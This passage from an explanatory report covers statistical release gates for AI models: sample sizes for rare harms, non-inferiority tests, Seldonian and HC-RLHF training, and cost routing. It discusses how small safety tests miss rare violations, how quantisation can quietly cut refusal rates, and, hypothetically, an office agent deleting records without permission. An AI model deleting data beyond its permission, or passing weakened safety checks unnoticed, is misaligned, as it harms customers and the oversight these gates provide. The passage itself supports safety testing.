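- **Modification protocol:** the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results it must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

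If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it lists. These can include retraining the model on new data of the same kind, making it work with another brand of scanner, or adapting it to a particular group within the original patient population. The device must keep its intended use. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites.

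ContaCT checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist if it finds them. The FDA approved it in 2018, before the agency proposed such plans. Feng and colleagues report that it detected 87% of suspected blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. A plan for a program like this could allow retraining on more scans. Using the program to look for tumours would change its intended use, so the manufacturer would need a new review.

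The plan would also have to state which results are good enough. Under the 5-point margin in Feng and colleagues' simulations, a version with 83% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be acceptable. It would raise fewer false alarms but miss four more of every 100 blockages. Before retraining, the regulator and manufacturer would have to decide whether to allow that trade-off.

If the new version misses the required results, or the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, the change is outside the plan and will probably need a new submission. Selling a device after such a deviation is generally illegal. Changing the plan itself usually requires another review. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, though companies may leave out trade secrets. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that the number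 of these plans rose sharply in 2024, mainly for heart and radiology devices.

An AI team could adopt the same division. It might ship routine retrained versions of the office agent whenever they pass agreed tests, but require a full review before the agent gets permission to send emails or delete records. Someone other than the engineers who want the change would need to approve the plan, since no regulator does so for most office software.

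The law also protects against drift. When a manufacturer uses a device with a change control plan as the predicate for a new one, it must compare the new device with the predicate as the FDA originally authorised it, before any changes under the plan. A series of small losses under the plan therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. A changed version can become a predicate itself, but only after the FDA reviews and clears it in a new submission, whereas the office team's reference moved with every release.

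## How much evidence shows that a candidate has passed?

Suppose the office team runs each candidate on 20,000 test tasks. The limit is still 5 severe violations per 10,000 tasks, so a candidate at the limit would average 10 violations per test. The simplest rule is to pass any candidate that causes at most 10.

Under this rule, a bad candidate can easily pass by luck. Take one whose true rate is 6 per 10,000. It causes 12 violations in an average test, but some tests produce fewer. If m is the average number, the chance of seeing exactly k violations is very nearly

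P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 12, the chance of 10 or fewer violations is 35%, so the team would approve this candidate 35% of the time even though it breaks the limit.

The team could instead demand 95% confidence. A candidate then passes only if its result is so good that a version exactly at the limit would match it at most 5% of the time. For a version at the limit, m = 10 and

P(4 or fewer) = e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7 + 416.7) = 0.029

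Allowing a fifth violation would raise this to 0.067, so the team can accept at most 4. The table compares the two rules, assuming the rates given earlier for the four candidates are their true rates.

| Version | True rate per 10,000 | Average violations in the test | Passes with at most 10 | Passes with at most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Version with a rate of 6 | 6 | 12 | 35% | 0.8% |
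| Incumbent | 5 | 10 | 58% | 3% |
| B | 4 | 8 | 82% | 10% |
| C | 1 | 2 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| D | 0.9 | 1.8 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false approvals of the version with a rate of 6. However, it also rejects B nine times out of ten, even though B satisfies the limit, because 20,000 tasks are too few to show that it does.

Even with a confidence level of 95%, more than 5% of approved candidates can violate the limit. Suppose nine out of ten candidates that reach the test have a rate of 6 and the tenth is like B. Of every 100 candidates, an average of 0.7 bad ones and 1 good one pass the stricter rule, so about 40% of approvals are mistakes. This share is higher when the test rarely passes good candidates.

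How confident a team should be before approving a candidate depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur (2026) gives the standard rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A team should release a model if the probability that it is unsafe, times the harm from releasing an unsafe model, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the harm from an unnecessary delay. Suppose the team thinks a candidate is equally likely to have a safe rate of 4 violations per 10,000 tasks or an unsafe rate of 6, and then sees 8 violations in 20,000 tasks. That result is 2.1 times as likely at the safe rate, so the team should ship only if a false approval is no more than 2.1 times as bad as a false rejection. When the potential harm is severe, a false approval is usually far worse than that.

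### Sample sizes for rare harms

More test tasks reduce both kinds of mistake. The power of a test is the probability that it passes a candidate that truly satisfies the rule. If p₀ is the limit and p₁ is the candidate's true rate, the number of tasks needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is about

n = (1.645 × √p₀ + 0.842 × √p₁)² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of false approval and 0.842 from the 80% power. For B, p₀ = 0.0005 and p₁ = 0.0004, which gives about 288,000 tasks. A more exact calculation gives roughly 290,000. In a test of that size, a version at the limit would cause 145 violations on average and B would cause 116. The team could accept up to about 125.

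The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the gap between the candidate's rate and the limit. A version with a rate of 4.5 would need about 1.2 million tasks, while C would need about 12,600. With 12,600 tasks, the team could accept 2 violations, and C would pass 87% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows that a test needs more trials if it allows more failures. For a much looser limit, a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence, the test needs 45 trials if it allows no failures, 77 if it allows one, and 105 if it allows two.

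The smallest test that can ever show that a candidate meets the limit is one with no violations at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the office team's limit, that is

3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 tasks

Drug researchers use the same rule to put an upper limit on how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. The test needs relatively few tasks, but it is strict, because a single violation fails the candidate. Even C would fail 45% of tests with 6,000 tasks.

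Even this minimum is large when the limit is stricter. To show that a candidate meets the limit of 0.1 violations per 10,000 tasks, which the team derived from a yearly total, the team would need 300,000 tasks without a violation.

Public safety tests are much smaller. Kaur examined eight, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of these, the team can be 95% confident only that its rate of harmful answers is below 57 per 10,000. A model with A's rate of 10 per 10,000 would get a perfect result 59% of the time. These tests are more useful for common harms, since 299 prompts without a failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that a rate is below 1%.

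Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more evidence, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

Teams can sometimes get more information from each trial, for example by breaking a rare harm into steps. Suppose the office agent reaches a point where it could delete customer records in 2% of tasks, and deletes them without permission in 2% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 4 violations per 10,000 tasks, or 0.04%, and a rate of 2% is much easier to measure than one of 0.04%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this idea, called multilevel splitting, to 1951. The method works only if the team can start tests from the intermediate point and the starting situations resemble those that arise in real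 use.

Another method makes failures more common and then extrapolates to normal conditions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes this approach and checks some of its estimates by direct counting. One count found 8 failures in 100,000 runs. Even with that many runs, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.6 failures per 10,000, wide enough to include both C and D. The extrapolated estimates get less certain further from the tested conditions, and their error bands assume that the trend has the right shape.

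Skilled attackers can also replace a large number of ordinary prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 attempts without harm to provide the same evidence using ordinary prompts that cause harm once in 1,000 attempts on an unsafe model and once in 2,000 on an acceptable one. But a campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers learn from each answer. Its success rates also have to come from tests on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and laboratories rarely report these rates.

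The team should choose the number of tasks before it starts. If it checks the results after every thousand tasks and stops the first time the candidate passes, the candidate gets many chances to pass by luck. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. Testing ends once an upper bound on the chance of meeting an unseen failure falls below a threshold.

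### Independent and representative tasks

All of these calculations assume that the test tasks are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. Real test sets often contain many variations on the same few situations. If the agent handles one badly, it will probably handle the similar ones badly too, and the test contains less information than its size suggests. Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by

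1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is now the number of tasks in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the team wrote its 20,000 tasks by making 25 versions of each of 800 situations, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the test is worth only about 5,900 independent tasks. That is too few to pass any candidate, even one with no violations. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the groups when the correlation matters.

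Repeating the same prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

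The tasks must also be representative of what users will ask for. If all of B's violations come from tasks that involve deleting files, and these make up 10% of real tasks but only 1% of the test set, B's average rate on the test would be 0.4, lower than D's. A larger test with the same mix of tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong number. To avoid this, the team can test deletion tasks separately and weight the result by how common they are in real use.

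Kaur compared two popular safety tests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. Prompts within the tests were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real questions. The tests may still be good, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers and the real questions came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether the tests resemble them. No sample size can protect against a harm that the tests do not measure.

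### Non-inferiority tests

Many release rules compare a candidate with the incumbent instead of with a fixed limit. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least the allowed margin, and the candidate passes only if the data give good evidence against that assumption.

Take the earlier example of a 1% margin on podcast listening, and suppose an experiment shows a fall of 0.3%. How much this estimate would vary between repeated experiments is its standard error. If the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, the upper 95% limit on the fall is

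0.3 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.8%

The limit is below 1%, so the change passes. If the standard error is 0.6, the limit is 1.3% and the change fails, although the observed fall is the same. Passing is therefore harder with a smaller experiment, so people who want the change have a reason to collect enough data.

An inferiority test instead treats the candidate as no worse unless there is good evidence of harm, so a candidate can pass more easily when the experiment is smaller. Suppose the office team tests A and the incumbent on 20,000 tasks each. A causes twice as many violations as the incumbent, but an inferiority test would fail to detect this about half the time.

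Rare harms also make non-inferiority tests expensive. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the number of tasks each version needs for 95% confidence and 80% power is about

n = 6.2 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / margin²

For task success, with p = 76% and a margin of 1 percentage point, this gives about 22,600 tasks for each version. For severe violations, with a rate of 5 per 10,000 and a margin of 0.5 per 10,000, it gives about 2.5 million tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers if the versions tend to fail on the same ones.

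### Spotify's decision rule

Spotify combines both kinds of test in one written rule. Schultzberg and colleagues sort metrics into four types, and under the rule, a change should ship only if it meets all four conditions.

| Type of metric | Condition for shipping | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one shows a significant improvement | Superiority | Minutes of music played |
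| Guardrail | Every one shows that any worsening is smaller than the margin | Non-inferiority | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None shows a significant worsening | Inferiority | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | None shows that the experiment is faulty | Depends on the fault | Whether the two groups have the expected sizes |

Spotify also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration, which can block a change that passes its guardrail. If podcast listening fell by 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1, the fall would be well within the 1% margin but almost certainly real. Schultzberg and colleagues include the second test partly because experimenters choose their own margins and may make them too wide.

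They acknowledge that finding no deterioration does not prove that none exists. Requiring non-inferiority for every metric would be more rigorous, but someone would have to choose a margin for each one. With the weaker test, Spotify can watch important business metrics in every experiment without asking its engineers to set anything up.

### Error rates across several gates

When researchers run many tests, they usually make each one stricter, because every test is another chance of a lucky result. This correction is necessary for Spotify's success metrics, since one improvement is enough. If a change has no effect on five independent metrics and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is

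1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Testing each metric at 1% instead keeps the total at or below 5%.

Guardrail tests don't need this correction. To be approved, a candidate that truly violates a guardrail has to pass the test for that guardrail, and the chance of this is at most 5%. Having to pass the other tests as well cannot raise that chance. Even if the office team added a hundred safety guardrails, a candidate that violates one of them would still have at most a 5% chance of approval.

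The cost of more gates is that good candidates fail more often. With ten independent gates that each have 80% power, a candidate that satisfies every requirement passes all ten with probability

0.8¹⁰ = 11%

If five gates each have 80% power and their results are independent, a good candidate passes all five 33% of the time. To raise that chance, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable risk of false rejection among the gates. If the team wants a good candidate to pass ten gates at least 80% of the time, each gate may reject it at most 2% of the time (20% / 10), so each needs 98% power. This works whether or not the results are correlated, because the chance that at least one gate rejects the candidate is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. For a typical gate, raising the power from 80% to 98% takes about 2.2 times as much data.

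Spotify's full rule divides the risk slightly differently. The success metrics count as one more condition, so with G guardrails there are G + 1 shares. The deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change by false alarm. If their combined false-alarm rate is a, and b is the acceptable rate of false rejection for the whole decision, each success and guardrail test may miss a good result with probability

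(b − a) / ((1 − a) × (G + 1))

With b = 20%, a = 5% and five guardrails, this is 2.6%. If a were as large as b, false alarms alone could use up the whole allowance, and no amount of data would fix that.

Schultzberg and colleagues checked the rule in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails, two additional deterioration metrics and two quality tests. They ran each setting 100,000 times, aiming to approve at least 80% of good changes and at most 5% of changes with no effect. The table compares Spotify's corrections with no correction and with the common practice of making every test stricter.

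| Correction | Good changes approved, independent metrics | Good changes approved, highly correlated metrics | Changes with no effect approved, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 62% | 11% |
| Every test made stricter | 32% | 76% | 4% |
| Spotify's corrections | 86% | 95% | 5% |

Making every test stricter controlled false approvals but still blocked about two-thirds of good changes when the metrics were independent. Spotify's corrections met both targets, partly by using larger experiments. When the metrics were highly correlated, these were larger than necessary.

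Spotify still uses this approach. Schultzberg and colleagues give the same rule for success and guardrail metrics, with the same two corrections, in a summary that Spotify updated in May 2026. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of experiments after a guardrail gets worse. This suggests that guardrails affect many decisions, but it doesn't show how many of the rolled-back changes were truly harmful.

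Spotify's testing software now also lets teams check a guardrail with an inferiority test alone. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* explains that this does not require a larger experiment, because the test checks only for evidence of harm. That may be reasonable for podcast listening, but it is a poor choice for severe violations, because a candidate would pass if the test were too small to detect them.

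According to Schultzberg and colleagues, experimenters also hesitate to add guardrail metrics that need a lot of data. If managers still consider the omitted metrics when making the decision, the calculated error rates no longer apply. Spotify has also changed how it judges its testing programme. InfoQ's *Beyond Win Rates* (2025) describes a measure that counts all experiments with results clear enough for a decision, not only those that find an improvement. It therefore includes well-designed experiments that stop a harmful change.

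### Seldonian algorithms

So far, the team has tested candidates that engineers had already built. A learning algorithm can also include the test, so that it returns a new model only when there is enough evidence that the model is safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and chooses a maximum failure probability δ (delta). The algorithm must satisfy

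Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, if many people ran the algorithm on separate sets of data, at most 5% of them would get an unacceptable solution. The usual design has three steps:

1. **Split the data.** The algorithm sets part of the data aside for a safety test.
2. **Select a candidate.** Using the rest, it looks for a solution that performs well on the main objective and is likely to pass the test.
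3. **Run the safety test.** It uses the data set aside to calculate an upper limit on g. If the limit is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The separate data matter because a search through many solutions tends to find some that look safe only by luck. For the same reason, the safety test is run on only one candidate. If ten independent versions slightly above the limit each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. A team that tests many changes over time faces the same problem.

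The second step can change which version the office team should choose. With perfect information, B is the best candidate under a limit of 5. In a safety test of 20,000 tasks, B has a 10% chance of passing and C has a 95% chance. If the team keeps the incumbent whenever the candidate fails, its expected task success is 76.5% with B and 77.9% with C. It should therefore select C unless it can run a larger test.

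Thomas and colleagues tried their approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

Thomas and colleagues also used simulated people with type 1 diabetes to test algorithms that adjust how much insulin a person takes before a meal. A standard algorithm's reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, yet the algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The results illustrate the difference between penalising a harm and requiring evidence that it has not increased, though the researchers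 did not intend either algorithm for real patients.

The guarantee depends on how the safety test calculates its upper limit. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools the paper uses, works for any measurement with a known range, but it needs a lot of data. For a test with no violations, it requires

n = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.0005²) ≈ 6 million tasks

The exact calculation for yes-or-no results needs only 6,000. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, says strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical, so it proposes "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms. These rely on approximations such as Student's t-test, a common method for averages.

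These approximations can fail badly for rare harms. The t-test estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary. If a candidate causes no violations in 50 tasks, the results do not vary, so the calculated upper limit is zero and the candidate passes any threshold. A team that counts rare violations should use the exact calculation instead.

### High-confidence safety constraints for language models

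*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the Seldonian design to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which sets a limit on the model's average harmfulness score but doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet it on new prompts.

HC-RLHF changes the training constraint to

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

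The second term is a safety margin. K depends on the required confidence and the numbers of prompts in each training step and in the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues then enlarge the margin, because trying many adjustments on the same data during training can make the cost look lower than it is.

After training, the model answers prompts from the separate safety set, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. Suppose the average cost on those prompts is −0.5, the standard deviation is 6, and the highest average cost allowed is 0. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound is about −0.3, so the algorithm returns the model. With 100 prompts, the bound is about 0.5, so the algorithm returns "no solution found".

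The researchers used HC-RLHF to train three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared one of these with a Safe RLHF model on 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF model's answers more helpful on 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF model's on 30, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, the figures were 46, 29 and 25. With so few prompts, chance could explain much of the difference in harmlessness.

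The method produced no unsafe models in 30 runs intended to check the guarantee at δ = 0.1. By the exact version of the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which narrowly supports the promised limit of 10%. But every trained model also passed its safety test, so the experiment shows that the training produced safe models under these conditions, not that the test would have stopped an unsafe one. The runs also drew their training data from the same collection, so they were not fully independent.

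Another experiment used 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test, with five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF produced a model within the limit every time, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. The researchers ran each setting only once, which they caution is too few runs to establish a failure rate.

Like the limit in Safe RLHF, the guarantee covers only the average cost, and it also depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues left out the part of Safe RLHF's training that gives harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs, and used only comparisons of which answer is more harmful. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so a limit of 0 does not by itself separate harmful answers from harmless ones. A team would need people to label some answers before it could choose a meaningful limit.

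The theory also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the safety test, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that changes in language or new kinds of attack can weaken the guarantee. Finally, the theory counts "no solution found" as a safe result, which is true only if the team has a safe fallback, usually the incumbent.

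## How are cost and latency optimised once the safety thresholds are met?

Once a team has chosen a model, it can usually run that model in several ways, some much cheaper or faster than others. It can look for savings without reopening the argument about safety if it sets limits on safety, quality and speed, and minimises cost within them:

1. Reject every version that exceeds the limit on severe violations.
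2. Reject every version whose task success is below a minimum, called the quality floor.
3. Reject every version that exceeds the limit on latency, the time users wait for a result.
4. Ship the cheapest version left.

The three rejections can happen in any order. Checking speed first saves money, because a few hundred tasks are enough to estimate speed fairly well, while estimating the rate of severe violations takes many thousands.

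Suppose the office team has chosen C, and its engineers have prepared four versions. The numbers are again fictional.

| Version of C | Task success (%) | Severe violations per 10,000 tasks | Cents per task | 95th-percentile latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 78 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Compressed | 77.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Distilled | 77 | 6 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Routed | 76.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

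The compressed version stores C's weights less precisely. The distilled version is a much smaller model trained to imitate C. The routed version sends easy tasks, such as looking up a meeting time, to a small, cheap model and the rest to the compressed version.

The system must cause at most 5 violations per 10,000 tasks, succeed on at least 76% of tasks and take at most 5 seconds. The full model is too slow, and the distilled model causes too many violations. The routed version is the cheaper of the other two, so the team ships it. It costs $160,000 a year for 10 million tasks, compared with $350,000 for the full model.

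A single score can give a different answer. Suppose the team uses

score = task success − violations − 10 × cents per task

The distilled model scores highest, with 62 points, followed by the routed version with 59, the compressed version with 55.3 and the full model with 42. Doubling the weight on violations would put the routed version ahead, by 57.5 to 56. But if the distilled model's cost then fell from 0.9 to 0.5 cents, it would lead again with 60. A price cut can therefore make up for violations when a single score decides. MoMHa's score, which subtracts a penalty for tokens, allows the same trade-off. The distilled model would fail a gate however little it cost.

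The team can see how each limit affects the choice by changing one at a time. Raising the quality floor to 77% rules out the routed version and leaves the compressed one, which costs $50,000 a year more. Relaxing the latency limit to 7 seconds lets the full model pass but saves nothing, because it is the most expensive version. Lowering the safety limit to 1 violation rules out every version except the full model, which is too slow, so none passes. The team would then have to make the full model faster or let users wait longer.

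The result also depends on what counts as cost. The routed version fails one more task per hundred than the compressed version. If each failure costs a customer 50 cents of staff time, that adds 0.5 cents per task, which cancels the saving. The routed version also causes 300 more severe violations a year. These don't affect the choice under the rule because both versions are under the limit, but the $50,000 saved is only about $167 per additional violation. A team that would pay more than that to prevent one should ship the compressed version.

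### Why the latency limit uses a percentile

The 95th-percentile latency is the time within which 95% of tasks finish. An average can hide long waits. If 90 of every 100 tasks take 2 seconds and the other 10 take 32, the average is 5 seconds but the 95th percentile is 32 seconds, so this version fails.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning partly because of "very long tail latencies", meaning the slowest responses were far slower than the rest.

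A latency limit at the 95th percentile does not restrict the slowest 5% of tasks. If slow tasks occur independently, someone who runs 20 tasks a day has a 64% chance of getting at least one on any given day. The team can add a limit at the 99th percentile, or stop any task that runs too long and count it as a failure.

Agents make the problem worse because they call a model many times. If a task needs ten calls in a row and each has a 5% chance of being slow, about 40% of tasks include at least one slow call. The team should therefore measure the latency of the whole task, not of the individual calls.

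### Every saving is a new candidate

The team's test results for the full version of C do not carry over to a compressed or distilled version, because its weights are different. Each version has to pass the same gates. By the earlier sample-size formula, showing that the routed version meets the limit of 5 violations takes about 18,000 tasks. Running them costs about $290, at 1.6 cents each. Writing and grading the tasks costs more, but the routed version saves $190,000 a year compared with the full model.

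The main ways to shrink a model are quantisation, pruning and distillation. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the network. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers, so the small model learns little about situations that rarely appear in the training tasks. If few of those tasks give C a reason to delete records, the small model sees few examples of C refraining. It can then match C on ordinary work but be less safe.

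A quantised model can still give good answers while refusing far fewer harmful requests, so checking answer quality does not show that the model is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six small models. In nine combinations, answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by about 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that made up only 11 of the 51 combinations. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a model with a billion parameters fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

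Other formats did far less damage. In one that uses about 5 bits per weight, refusal changed by at most 3 points on each of the six models, as judged by a language model. Kadadekar only tested models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

Quantisation can also make a model more cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit versions. After quantisation, one model became more likely to produce harmful content in one kind of test. Another complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. The third showed no clear change. Some other 4-bit formats had no clear effect on the same models, so Kaya concludes that developers must compare each compressed version with its original.

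Kaya also found that 8-bit versions, which were almost identical to the originals, changed the verdict on some individual requests while the overall rate stayed about the same. A team should compare rates over many requests, because a few changed answers do not show that compression has made a model less safe.

Compression can affect fairness too. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports tests of three models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. At 3 bits per weight, the models developed stereotyped tendencies on 6% to 21% of the questions on which they had shown no bias at full precision. Their tendency to answer "unknown" fell by 17.4%.

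The method of quantisation also matters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that quantisation during training tends to weaken safety, while results for quantisation after training are inconclusive. One of those studies suggested that moderate quantisation may help a model resist attacks. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to repair the safety of a quantised model. The repair changes the weights again, so the repaired model would also need to pass the gates.

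### Serving faults at Anthropic

Changes that reduce cost or latency should get a new review even when they don't alter the model's weights. The faults Anthropic found in its servers in 2025 illustrate the risk of skipping that review.

On 25 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers. A feature meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic withdrew the change eight days later.

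The approximate method for finding the most probable next word, mentioned earlier, was also used to save computing time. Since December 2024 a workaround had hidden a fault in it. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the surrounding code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the original problem. Wrong results then appeared, but only with some model configurations and some batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a server handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

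Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a release to canary groups. The evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and so can still pass a test. It also admits relying too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, made the faults harder to trace.

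Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that users reach. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable words. Engineers had discovered during the investigation that this method was no longer much slower, so the company had been taking a risk for little gain in speed.

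A similar mistake followed in March 2026. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, Claude Code began deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour without activity. It should have done this once per session, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers took a week to find the cause. The change was meant to reduce costs but probably increased them for some users, because the bug also prevented the system from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes that this used up customers' allowances faster.

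In both cases, Anthropic describes worse answers, not severe harm. But a fault that removes an agent's earlier reasoning could also remove its reason for not deleting a file. The office team should run its safety tests on the complete system, with the same hardware, settings and batch sizes that customers will use.

### Routing and cascades

A router saves money by choosing a model for each request. In a cascade, a cheap model tries first, and the system passes the request to a more expensive model if the answer seems unreliable. *RouteNLP* (2026) states the goal as

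minimise average cost, subject to average quality ≥ floor

where the cost of a request includes every model that worked on it. Suppose the office team tries the distilled model first and passes a share e of tasks to the compressed version. The average cost is 0.9 + 2.1e cents. If e is above 57%, the cascade costs more than using the compressed version for everything.

A cascade also needs a reliable sign that an answer is wrong. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes recent systems that turn a model's uncertainty into an estimated probability of error for each request. With agents, the decision whether to escalate to a stronger model has to be made before the agent acts, because even a perfect estimate is too late if the cheap model has already deleted a customer's records.

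*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports that its router cost 20.8% to 34.0% less than a strong competing router at about the same performance. At one setting, its router scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 and cost 31.6% less.

How much a team saves depends on its quality floor. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), teams typically set this floor at 95% to 99% of the best model's quality. For C, that is 74.1% to 77.2% task success. The routed version meets a floor of 74.1% but not one of 77.2%.

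Limits on the average have the same weakness here as in the earlier split between A and C. If the team sent a random 79% of tasks to the distilled model and the rest to the compressed version, the mixture would meet every limit on average and cost 1.15 cents per task, even though the distilled model fails the safety gate. To prevent this, the team can require each model to meet the safety limit on the tasks it receives.

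Using a router to choose a model for each request may not reduce harm much. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that the benefit was small when requests came from categories missing from the router's training data.

### Choosing a router with a margin

The cheapest router that passes a test has often passed by luck. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*. In their setup, a router may decline some requests. An operator promises that the router's average loss, a measure of wrong answers, will stay below a limit and that it will answer at least a stated share of requests. They call this promise a contract.

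The researchers used stored answers from several models on 19 families of tasks. They built a list of possible routers with 20% of the data, tested them on another 20%, and used the remaining 60% to check whether the chosen router met its contract. They repeated this with 20 random splits and six contracts. The cheapest router that passed the test broke its contract in 32% of releases, missing a limit by about 3 percentage points on average when it did.

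Their alternative, MARC-P, works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random samples from the test results and use them to calculate a cautious upper limit on each router's loss and a cautious lower limit on the share of requests it answers.
2. Keep only routers whose cautious figures satisfy the contract with at least 5 percentage points to spare.
3. Find the cheapest of these, and keep any others that cost at most 25% more.
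4. Ship the one with the largest total margin. If no router is left after step 2, ship none.

| Rule | Cases in which it shipped a router | Shipped routers that broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the test | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Fixed margin of 10 percentage points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Formal statistical test (LTT-Holm) | 78.4% | 0.1% |

MARC-P shipped a router almost as often as the simplest rule, usually by replacing the cheapest router with another. For this reliability, the routers it shipped cost about 2.4 times as much per request on average as the simplest rule's, although the two rules did not always ship in the same cases. The fixed margin did nearly as well as MARC-P, and the difference in their costs was small enough to be chance. A team that can't calculate the cautious limits could get most of the benefit from a generous margin.

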